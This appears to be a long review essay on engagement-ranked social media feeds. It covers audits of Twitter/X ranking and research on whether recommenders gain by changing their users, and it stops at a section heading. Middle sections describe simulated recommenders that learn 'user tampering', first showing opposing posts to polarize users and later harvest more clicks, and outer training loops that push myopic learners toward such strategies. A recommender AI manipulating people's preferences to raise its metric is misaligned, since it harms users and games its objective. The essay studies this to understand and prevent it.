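*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

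The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much values typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets, 46 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed such hostility, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological feed. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

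Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their feeds for retention and people return to things that make them feel good. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety. This is some evidence against the idea that testing for retention will cancel out the faults of the proxy the algorithm optimizes.

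In the most relevant result, people asked what they wanted rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall than chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 SD lower, so the chronological tweet would be rated higher about 55 times in 100. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm is much better at raising its proxy than at raising the target.

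The second audit compares posts with people's values rather than their opinions of each post. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 for a study led from Stanford, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers measured which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed and compared that ranking with each person's own. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order, and −1 would mean they were in reverse order.

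The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication found a similar correlation for Democrats and a very slightly positive one for Republicans. So people follow accounts that share their values, but X tends to select the posts from those accounts that fit their values less well.

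This weak correlation doesn't by itself mean that people see posts attacking their beliefs. It would also appear if many people ranked caring among their top values and posts about caring rarely did well. The algorithm did demote posts about caring and promote posts about tradition, security and following rules.

Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of the mismatch. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of these actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm will show them more such posts, and they will reply to those too. This can happen without any part of the system representing annoyance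 or aiming to cause it.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so if the same share applies, the explanation rests on about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's own article, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the study. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, showed the opposite pattern. It also claims that the better the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, the further it drifts from what people care about. That would be important evidence for Russell's claim that smarter algorithms do worse, but the study looked at only one algorithm.

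### Isn't engagement still better than nothing?

A defender of engagement ranking can accept all these results and still point out that people mostly engage with things they like. A platform has to choose which posts to show. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of X write around 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred. Most of the rest wouldn't interest any given person, and clicks and likes are an easy way to find the ones that would.

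The models allow for this defence. In another version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more moreish content is also better content, as a funny video might be. If the value of each item rises from 2 towards 2.8 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the other numbers in the table above stay the same, net value and the number of items viewed both climb from 5 to 6 as p rises to 0.5. Only beyond that point does net value fall while views keep rising, and at maximum engagement, nearly 14 items, the user is still left with nothing. A platform that pursued engagement only moderately would therefore benefit its users.

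People also use ranked feeds far more than the alternatives. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which deactivating Facebook or switching to a chronological feed reduced usage and engagement by around 20 to 50 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks because usage is close to the proxy itself, and the potato chip guest would also eat less if the host stopped refilling the bowl.

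Neither audit refutes the defence, because both compared the algorithm with posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. That is a much tougher standard than a random sample of 400 million posts, so an algorithm that barely beats the chronological feed may still be far better than chance. In Milli and colleagues' study, the ranked feed performed slightly better overall than the chronological feed.

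The audits are evidence against the stronger claim that engagement tracks what people want closely enough for the difference not to matter. For political tweets, sorting by time alone gave people more of what they said they wanted than ranking by predicted behaviour did. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked their feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order. However, all of these posts had already been selected for an engagement feed. A score can be good at separating interesting posts from the many dull ones and still be useless for ordering the few at the top, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

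The audits can't show where a feed lies on the curve from helpful to harmful. Each compared one ranking with one baseline over a short period, and neither varied how strongly the ranker optimized its proxy. The audits also describe older versions of the feed, because X has changed its model and weights since 2024.

### Changing the measure

If the proxy causes the harm, changing the proxy should change the harm. Milli and colleagues tried ranking by stated preferences instead, using the roughly twenty tweets they had collected for each person. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups than Twitter's feed, and readers felt happier.

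The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. Ranking everybody's feed this way could therefore strengthen echo chambers, where people hear mostly from those who already agree with them. The new feed didn't make readers feel significantly better about their opponents than Twitter's own feed did.

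A survey answer is also a proxy, and this one left out any benefit of hearing from the other side. This may be partly because the survey asked about one tweet at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults asked to describe an ideal feed considered the balance of perspectives across the whole feed, which a rating of a single post can't capture. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. But they could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform might have plenty of civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to see.

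Platforms already use surveys to some extent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) came out of a workshop with 18 experts, including people from seven large platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the participants agreed that including survey answers in a ranking can improve retention. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are rare and hard to predict, and partly because platforms earn money from the time people spend on them.

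X may have accidentally provided a more direct test. In response to the Stanford study, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, posts designed to make people angry. Bier said X had since given much more weight to replies on friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If that's right, changing a number in the scoring formula removed most of one kind of harm without changing how much the system planned. But this is a former executive's statement about X's own product, not a published experiment.

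The largest independent experiment found much smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and another added news from credible outlets.

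Together, the alternative rankings reduced dislike of the other party by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, enough to undo about two and a half years of growth at the average rate of recent decades. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. Active time fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by about 19 on X, so the less divisive rankings didn't reduce use on every platform.

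These results suggest that ranking causes some polarization, but not that it causes most of it. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that brought back chronological feeds, found no effect on polarization. Still, the extension worked only on desktop, and it mostly rearranged or replaced posts in feeds the platforms had already assembled. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, because people would then have a reason to write different posts.

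## Does a recommender gain by changing its users?

The harms described so far can occur without anyone's tastes changing. Russell's incentive claim, however, is that a recommender can get more clicks by changing what people like. Whether that is true depends on the objective, the training method and how easily people change. Researchers have learned a fair amount about the first two from theory and simulations, but they have mostly had to assume how easily people change.

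*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users get easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own earlier outputs, as happens when a recommender changes its users. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. A site full of inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and those who stay may be the easiest to predict. The articles may also change a particular reader's interests, which is closer to what Russell had in mind.

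Some of these shifts are welcome. People install collision warnings so that the driver will brake and the predicted crash won't happen. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what pupils believe. The news recommender is a problem because its designers wanted better predictions, but their accuracy score can't show whether the predictions improved or the readers became more predictable.

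### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

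Suppose football fans click very predictably and everyone else clicks erratically. A recommender's accuracy would rise if everyone else left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. Training that scores each prediction separately hides this incentive, because a prediction's score doesn't depend on who visits next week. Training on accuracy over a whole year might reveal it. Even then, the recommender might never act on it, because it is hard to learn which articles drive people away, and improving its predictions for existing users might raise accuracy more.

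Russell's incentive claim is about whether the incentive is present, and his learning claim is about whether the system pursues it. zdgroff's doubts are also mostly about pursuit, because they are that making people predictable is hard and that the gain is probably small. A hidden incentive matters particularly for myopic rankers, because later effects still change how well they perform. An engineer might therefore accidentally reveal the incentive by changing the training method, even if the objective stays the same.

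### A game that tests for myopia

To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues built a game so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

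In both rows, defecting gives a reward 1/2 higher than cooperating. But a learner that always defects stays in the top row and gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates stays in the bottom row and gets 0. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worth doing if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. A myopic learner, with γ at 0, should always defect.

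A learner passes the test by defecting, because cooperating is the behaviour the designers don't want. Cooperating corresponds to showing the angry political video, which loses a click today but makes later clicks more likely.

Plain myopic learners passed the test, hardly ever settling on cooperation. The researchers trained them with REINFORCE, the method YouTube adapted for its recommender. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best-performing 20 per cent. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still had γ at 0, but large populations often failed the test by ending up cooperating. Failures became more common with more learners and shorter intervals.

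The table helps explain this. The outer loop compares learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. By then a steady cooperator is earning 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so the cooperator survives. The loop selects for the benefits of past cooperation, though nothing in it represents the future. This can happen even when the interval is a single step. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 1/2 once and −1/2 on every step after that, so it outscores the cooperators only on the first step.

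Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes: the outer loop covers a longer period than the learner does, and a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its past behaviour. They tested each one alone. An outer loop that summed the rewards over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if the longer period is a cause.

For the correlation, they used Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each action, with γ at 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs the learner came to cooperate most of the time. Learners tend to repeat themselves, so most of the evidence about defecting comes from steps after a defection, which pay −1/2, and most of the evidence about cooperating comes from steps after cooperation, which pay 0. Cooperating then looks better than it is. However, this happened only when the researchers started the learner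 off in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of losing by defecting. Without that start, every run learned to defect. So setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but I wouldn't be

 surprised if this particular failure were rare.

In a second test, a supervised learner guessed two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guess for each was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. Plain learners again guessed close to 0, but large populations under the outer loop often did not. This is relevant to feeds because most rankers are also supervised learners.

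It is less clear how far the result applies to A/B testing. Population-based training copies the trained networks themselves, often every few steps, which gives it far more control than staff have when they compare a handful of versions over several months. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that retraining and tuning short-term rankers might still push them towards long-term manipulative strategies. The game shows that such a push can exist, but not how strong it would be on a real platform.

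### A toy news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a user will click and uses its predictions to choose the top article. Showing an article always increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users who like what they see also visit more often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

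With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. These shifts could have happened simply because more accurate recommenders have more influence, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. The outer loop produced less shift than ordinary training below 60 per cent accuracy and more above it.

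This modestly supports Russell's view that more capable systems would have worse effects, since only fairly good predictors showed the extra shift. The 60 per cent figure applies only to this toy environment. The results also depended on the site starting with a roughly even mix of users, and on that mix changing faster than individual interests did. Part of the gain may therefore have come from changing who visited, whereas Russell's account is about changing people's politics.

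The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the simple tests, this eliminated the Q-learning failures and reduced cooperation to near-normal levels, although up to 20 per cent cooperation remained in small populations with one-step intervals.

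Moving recommenders between copies of the site did not work in the news experiment. Users' interests and the mix of users shifted about as much as before, and recommenders without the outer loop learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think the copies had become so different that good recommendations on one were poor on the next. A real platform would probably have the same problem, because its groups of users differ from the start.

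### The path through the user

A simulation describes one learner in one invented world. To reason about recommenders more generally, researchers draw causal influence diagrams. These have a node for each decision, reward and relevant fact about the world, and arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use one to examine whether a recommender has an incentive to influence its users' opinions.

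The definition of an *instrumental control incentive* relies on a slightly odd thought experiment in which one post influences a user's opinions, but we count the user's clicks on a different post. If changing the first post would change the expected clicks on the second, the recommender can affect its reward through the user's opinions. It has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions if this holds under every optimal policy.

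Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable in question, to the reward. A recommender that maximizes clicks meets this condition, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. But a path means only that the incentive would exist for some possible set of numbers, and the method can't distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one.

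Kasirzadeh and Evans extend the diagram to RL recommenders. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. The diagram therefore needs a node for the interests that the records don't show, and an arrow from each recommendation to that node, because reading can change a person's interests.

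A recommendation can change a user's later interests, which affect later clicks and therefore later reward. This change doesn't affect the reward for the current recommendation, so a system that counts only that reward gains nothing from changing the user's interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal of influencing users' hidden interests, meaning that it can influence them and would get more reward by doing so. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

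The definition of exploitation is helpful because it concerns what a policy does, but it seems too broad. Suppose a recommender only ever matches current tastes, but its posts happen to push people to the left. It will learn that people with a certain history now prefer left-wing posts, and will recommend more of those posts to them. It would have learned a different policy if its posts hadn't shifted people's politics, so it counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it never gave up clicks to change anybody. It would not count under the test that reallyeli proposed, which looks for clicks given up now to polarize people.

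### Rewarding predicted clicks

If a recommender can gain clicks by changing users' opinions, designers could try to remove that causal path. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. Changing the real user's opinions would then earn nothing. The model could be trained to predict how many clicks each post would get if people saw it alone. Path-specific objectives, a later technique, generalize the idea by leaving chosen causal paths out of the reward calculation.

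*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually train click models on records of people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people responded to influence differently, the records would be different, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. The recommender would still be adapting to how people can be influenced, although the diagram shows no path. According to the paper, this kind of analysis is reliable only if the processes in the diagram don't depend on one another in such ways.

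Kasirzadeh and Evans have a more practical worry. A person may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, and a recommender that relies on a model of their old interests would keep showing them too little of it. Updating the model from their clicks would fix this, but it would also once again let the recommender gain by changing their interests, which the designers wanted to prevent. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate the changes the feed caused from those that would have happened anyway.

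Remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated, mostly don't help against a recommender that polarizes its users. The recommender still gets one point per click, but its users click more.

### Thirty recommendations

To see whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five simulated users were strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the others.

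The researchers also added a rule for polarization, loosely based on experiments in which seeing opposing views made people more partisan. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75 per cent. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, but the recommender cannot change the centrist user.

A simplified calculation shows why tampering can pay. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value (an invented figure). The recommender shows some right-wing posts first and left-wing posts for the rest of the 30 steps:

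| Right-wing posts first | Chance of a click on left-wing posts afterwards | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 53% | 14.7 |
| 7 | 75% | about 18 |
| 10 | 75% | 16.0 |

Here, the best number of right-wing posts to show first is seven. If each post raised the chance by only a fiftieth of its value, the best number would be zero, because the clicks lost at first would outnumber those gained later. The best number also depends on how many recommendations the system makes. If each post raised the chance by a tenth, as before, but there were only five recommendations, showing one right-wing post first would reduce the expected total from 2 clicks to 1.86.

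The simulated recommender, which used Q-learning with γ = 0.999, learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts, and the second half showing them mainly left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it showed mainly left-wing posts first and then mainly right-wing ones. It showed the centrist mostly centrist posts. It also used the strategy on new users whose starting preferences differed from those of the five users in training.

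This is the behaviour that reallyeli's test is meant to detect, but tampering seems to have added little to the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the tampering policy with a crude one that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and the two earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering policy when a safer one was nearly as good. But some of the crude policy's reward may also have come from polarization, because about a third of its random recommendations would have been from the opposing side.

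The choice of algorithm also matters. The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy. Versions based on large neural networks, which are more practical for industry, might settle on a harmless policy even when tampering would score higher. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which policy scores highest than about which policy a commercial system would find. As a possible remedy, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining models so that long-horizon learning serves other parties, such as content creators, while the model of the user's engagement does not use RL.

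### Myopic recommenders move people too

Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared long-horizon and myopic recommenders. They trained both with the same set-up except for γ, which was 0.99 for the long-horizon recommender and 0 for the myopic one, so differences in the results should come from the horizon.

In the simulation, each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see, an assumption taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They also choose more consistently when their tastes lie in certain parts of the circle, most of all around 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it can gain by shifting users' tastes toward that direction.

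The users started at around 130 degrees. With random recommendations, they tended to drift towards 80 degrees, where there was a weaker peak in consistency. The RL recommender drove them to the stronger peak instead. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, though less far.

Carroll and colleagues score these changes by adding up three measures of how well the user's choices match the user's tastes. The first is ordinary engagement, which uses the user's tastes at the time. The second uses the tastes the user started with, and the third uses the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers also trained a penalized RL recommender to maximize the sum.

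| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalized RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the total in the last column, RL scored 35 per cent worse than the myopic recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than the penalized one. (The totals don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.) These percentages don't measure harm to anyone. On engagement alone, RL beat the myopic recommender by 31 per cent, so a company that looked only at engagement would have chosen RL, the recommender that changed its users most.

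The penalized recommender's win is unsurprising, because it was the only one of the three trained to increase the total. RL's loss to the myopic recommender is more informative, since neither was trained to account for starting tastes. With the penalty, engagement was 30 per cent lower than under ordinary RL, and slightly lower than under the myopic recommender.

In the simulation, the myopic recommender had nothing to gain from later changes in taste, but users still moved towards the tastes that made them easiest to engage. This fits reallyeli's explanation that such changes are a by-product. Keeping a recommender myopic therefore removes its reward for changing people without preventing the change, which makes tampering harder to detect by watching users.

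Carroll and colleagues therefore propose estimating a new recommender's effects before deployment. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to predict how tastes would develop under the new system. This worked reasonably well in the simulation. A penalized recommender trained entirely on the model's predictions scored 15.52 with the "real" simulated users, while an unpenalized one trained the same way scored 3.36. The model overestimated the original RL recommender's score, predicting 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the penalized one higher.

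The harder part is deciding which changes to penalize. Users' initial tastes are a poor standard, because people often change for good reasons. Random recommendations are meant to show how people would change without a recommender, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that this "natural" change would make people more polarized. The penalty would then favour polarization. They suggest platforms could ask users directly, for instance, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Some of the answers would conflict with the platform's interests.

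### Users who are built to move

All three simulations assume that recommendations change users in ways that can raise the recommender's later performance. Krueger and colleagues say this shift occurs "by construction" in their simulated news site. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their own rule for how recommendations polarize users, and the only user their recommender didn't try to polarize was the centrist, whom the rule didn't affect. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which RL would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and warn that real settings may differ.

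The simulations are still useful for testing the reasoning behind Russell's incentive claim. They show that a long-horizon recommender can learn a tampering strategy without being told to, and that an outer loop can make myopic learners act as if they were optimizing for later rewards. But the claim also requires that recommendations can change real people enough for the strategy to increase engagement. In the thirty-post example, showing the strong left user a single right-wing post first increases total clicks only if it raises their later chance of clicking on left-wing posts by more than about 2.6 per cent in relative terms. A real effect might be smaller, or fade within a day.

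Researchers can simulate the users with a language model instead of writing the rule by hand. *SimUSER* (2025) describes an experiment in which 50 simulated users browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. The more pages they had seen, the higher they tended to rate action and horror films, particularly after more than 20 pages. They generally gave lower ratings to films from very different genres.

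Simulating users with a language model is an improvement because nobody had to specify how much each page should change a user's taste. But the model's training data probably included many descriptions of people growing to like what they see often, and the simulated users may just reproduce that pattern. The recommendations were also fixed in advance, so no recommender could learn to gain by changing these users.

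## Has a deployed recommender been shown to do this?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that a deployed recommender changes its users because the change brings in more clicks. There is good evidence that feeds can change people, but that is a weaker claim. Platforms have tried long-horizon recommenders on real users but have not checked whether the users' tastes changed.

### Three hypotheses

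Suppose someone joins a platform and a year later clicks on far more angry political posts than at first. On the matching hypothesis, the person liked such posts all along and the feed came to reflect that. On the by-product hypothesis, the feed showed the posts because the person was likely to click on them, and seeing so many changed the person's tastes. On the user tampering hypothesis, the feed showed the posts at least partly because seeing them would make the person click more later.

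| Hypothesis | Do the posts change the user? | Would the feed choose the same posts if the change brought no later clicks? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | No | Yes |
| By-product | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering | Yes | No |

An experiment on people can answer the question in the middle column. Answering the other question requires information about the recommender, such as which clicks it gives up and what it gains in return.

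Records of behaviour often can't even distinguish matching from the by-product hypothesis. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. For a week, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. The group's late-night use rose 14.75 per cent, and its overall engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

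The paper explains this as matching: the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, the campaign revealed that they liked it, and the recommender then gave them more. This is plausible, and the paper supports it with evidence on which users responded and what they saw later. But the clicks would have looked much the same if the campaign had created their taste for celebrity content.

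### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a deployed feed changes people comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

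The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
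| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All of the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The group that tested switching off was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed, and the algorithm showed less than half as many posts from news organizations. People who were new to the algorithm started following conservative political activists. After the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps seeing posts from accounts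 they found through it.

This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, and might react differently to the same posts.

The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so matching alone can't explain the change in opinions. The experiment supports the by-product hypothesis, at least for X in 2023. It doesn't test the tampering hypothesis, because the researchers didn't measure whether people whose opinions had shifted became more profitable or easier to predict. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on, but a feed full of popular posts would probably raise engagement even if nobody's opinions changed.

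The opinion shifts also don't look much like the ones Russell described. Partisanship and dislike of the other party didn't change, and Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. If the algorithm were making people more extreme to make them more predictable, one might expect it to push Democrats to the left. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the changes may be a by-product of ranking by engagement at a time when the most engaging political content happened to be conservative.

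Rewarding predicted follows is one way the system could come closer to tampering. If X's staff put a positive weight on them because people who follow more accounts use the app more, the company is selecting for a lasting change in its users, even though the ranker itself is myopic.

### Experiments that found little or no effect

In an experiment during the 2020 US election, switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed substantially reduced their time on the platforms and changed what they saw, but didn't detectably change their political attitudes, according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). This seems at first to contradict the result from X. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also found no change in attitudes, as Niskanen Center's *Are claims that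 social media polarizes us overblown?* notes.

But the chronological-feed experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X also had no effect. If an algorithm changes people mainly when they first encounter it, an experiment on people who have used it for years will not detect the change.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), explains the method. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the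 video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions.

In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and the researchers say their design can't address long-term exposure. The results are therefore compatible with those from X, where people had seven weeks to find new accounts and read their posts. The YouTube results suggest that one session of recommendations has very little effect on political views. That makes tampering harder to learn, because a recommender would have to detect a tiny effect of each choice.

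### Would tampering be worth the trouble?

This difficulty is central to zdgroff's objection that noise and the gain from serving users' current tastes would swamp any gain from making users more predictable. Changing somebody's politics presumably takes many videos. If a person will watch that many videos on a subject, the recommender already gains a lot from showing them, and any gain from changing the person would be small by comparison.

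The point about noise is strong. Suppose that showing a certain post leads to one extra click later for every hundred people who see it, and that monthly clicks per person have a standard deviation of 20. (Both figures are invented.) By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 64 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A large platform has that many users, but it would have to learn the effects of a great many posts on different kinds of people.

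Engineers at Spotify have run into this problem. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) report that even large and lasting changes to recommendations often have effects too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in behaviour. They compare estimating the long-term effect of one recommendation to estimating the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

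*Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It uses public review datasets to compare a recommender that always picks the item with the highest immediate reward against an approximation of the best long-term policy, and concludes that long-term effects in these data are insignificant. This is weaker support for zdgroff's position, since reviews may be a poor record of how recommendations affect people.

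The point about present tastes is less convincing. A long-horizon recommender can serve someone's tastes and change them at the same time. If two posts are equally likely to get a click now, the one with even a very small later gain is the better choice. That gain may be too small for a recommender to learn to pursue, but the incentive still exists.

In the same discussion, another user gave the example of Facebook's RL-based notification system. The user argued that Facebook's choice of method suggested at least some planning ahead, and that if the system's data about people reflected their preferences, the system would have an incentive to change those preferences. But the user added that a myopic method might have worked just as well.

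In their paper on the system, Gauci and colleagues describe a check that the software runs before engineers train an RL system. It looks for a recorded feature of the situation that the system's actions can change and that also predicts reward. If there is none, the problem can be reduced to a simpler one without planning. So the software searches for the kind of causal path that would make tampering possible. But many harmless features would pass too, such as how many notifications a person has recently received. The paper doesn't list the features used for notifications, and it doesn't measure what people wanted. The example shows that Facebook was using a method capable of tampering by 2018, but it is no evidence that tampering occurred.

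### Long-horizon recommenders on real users

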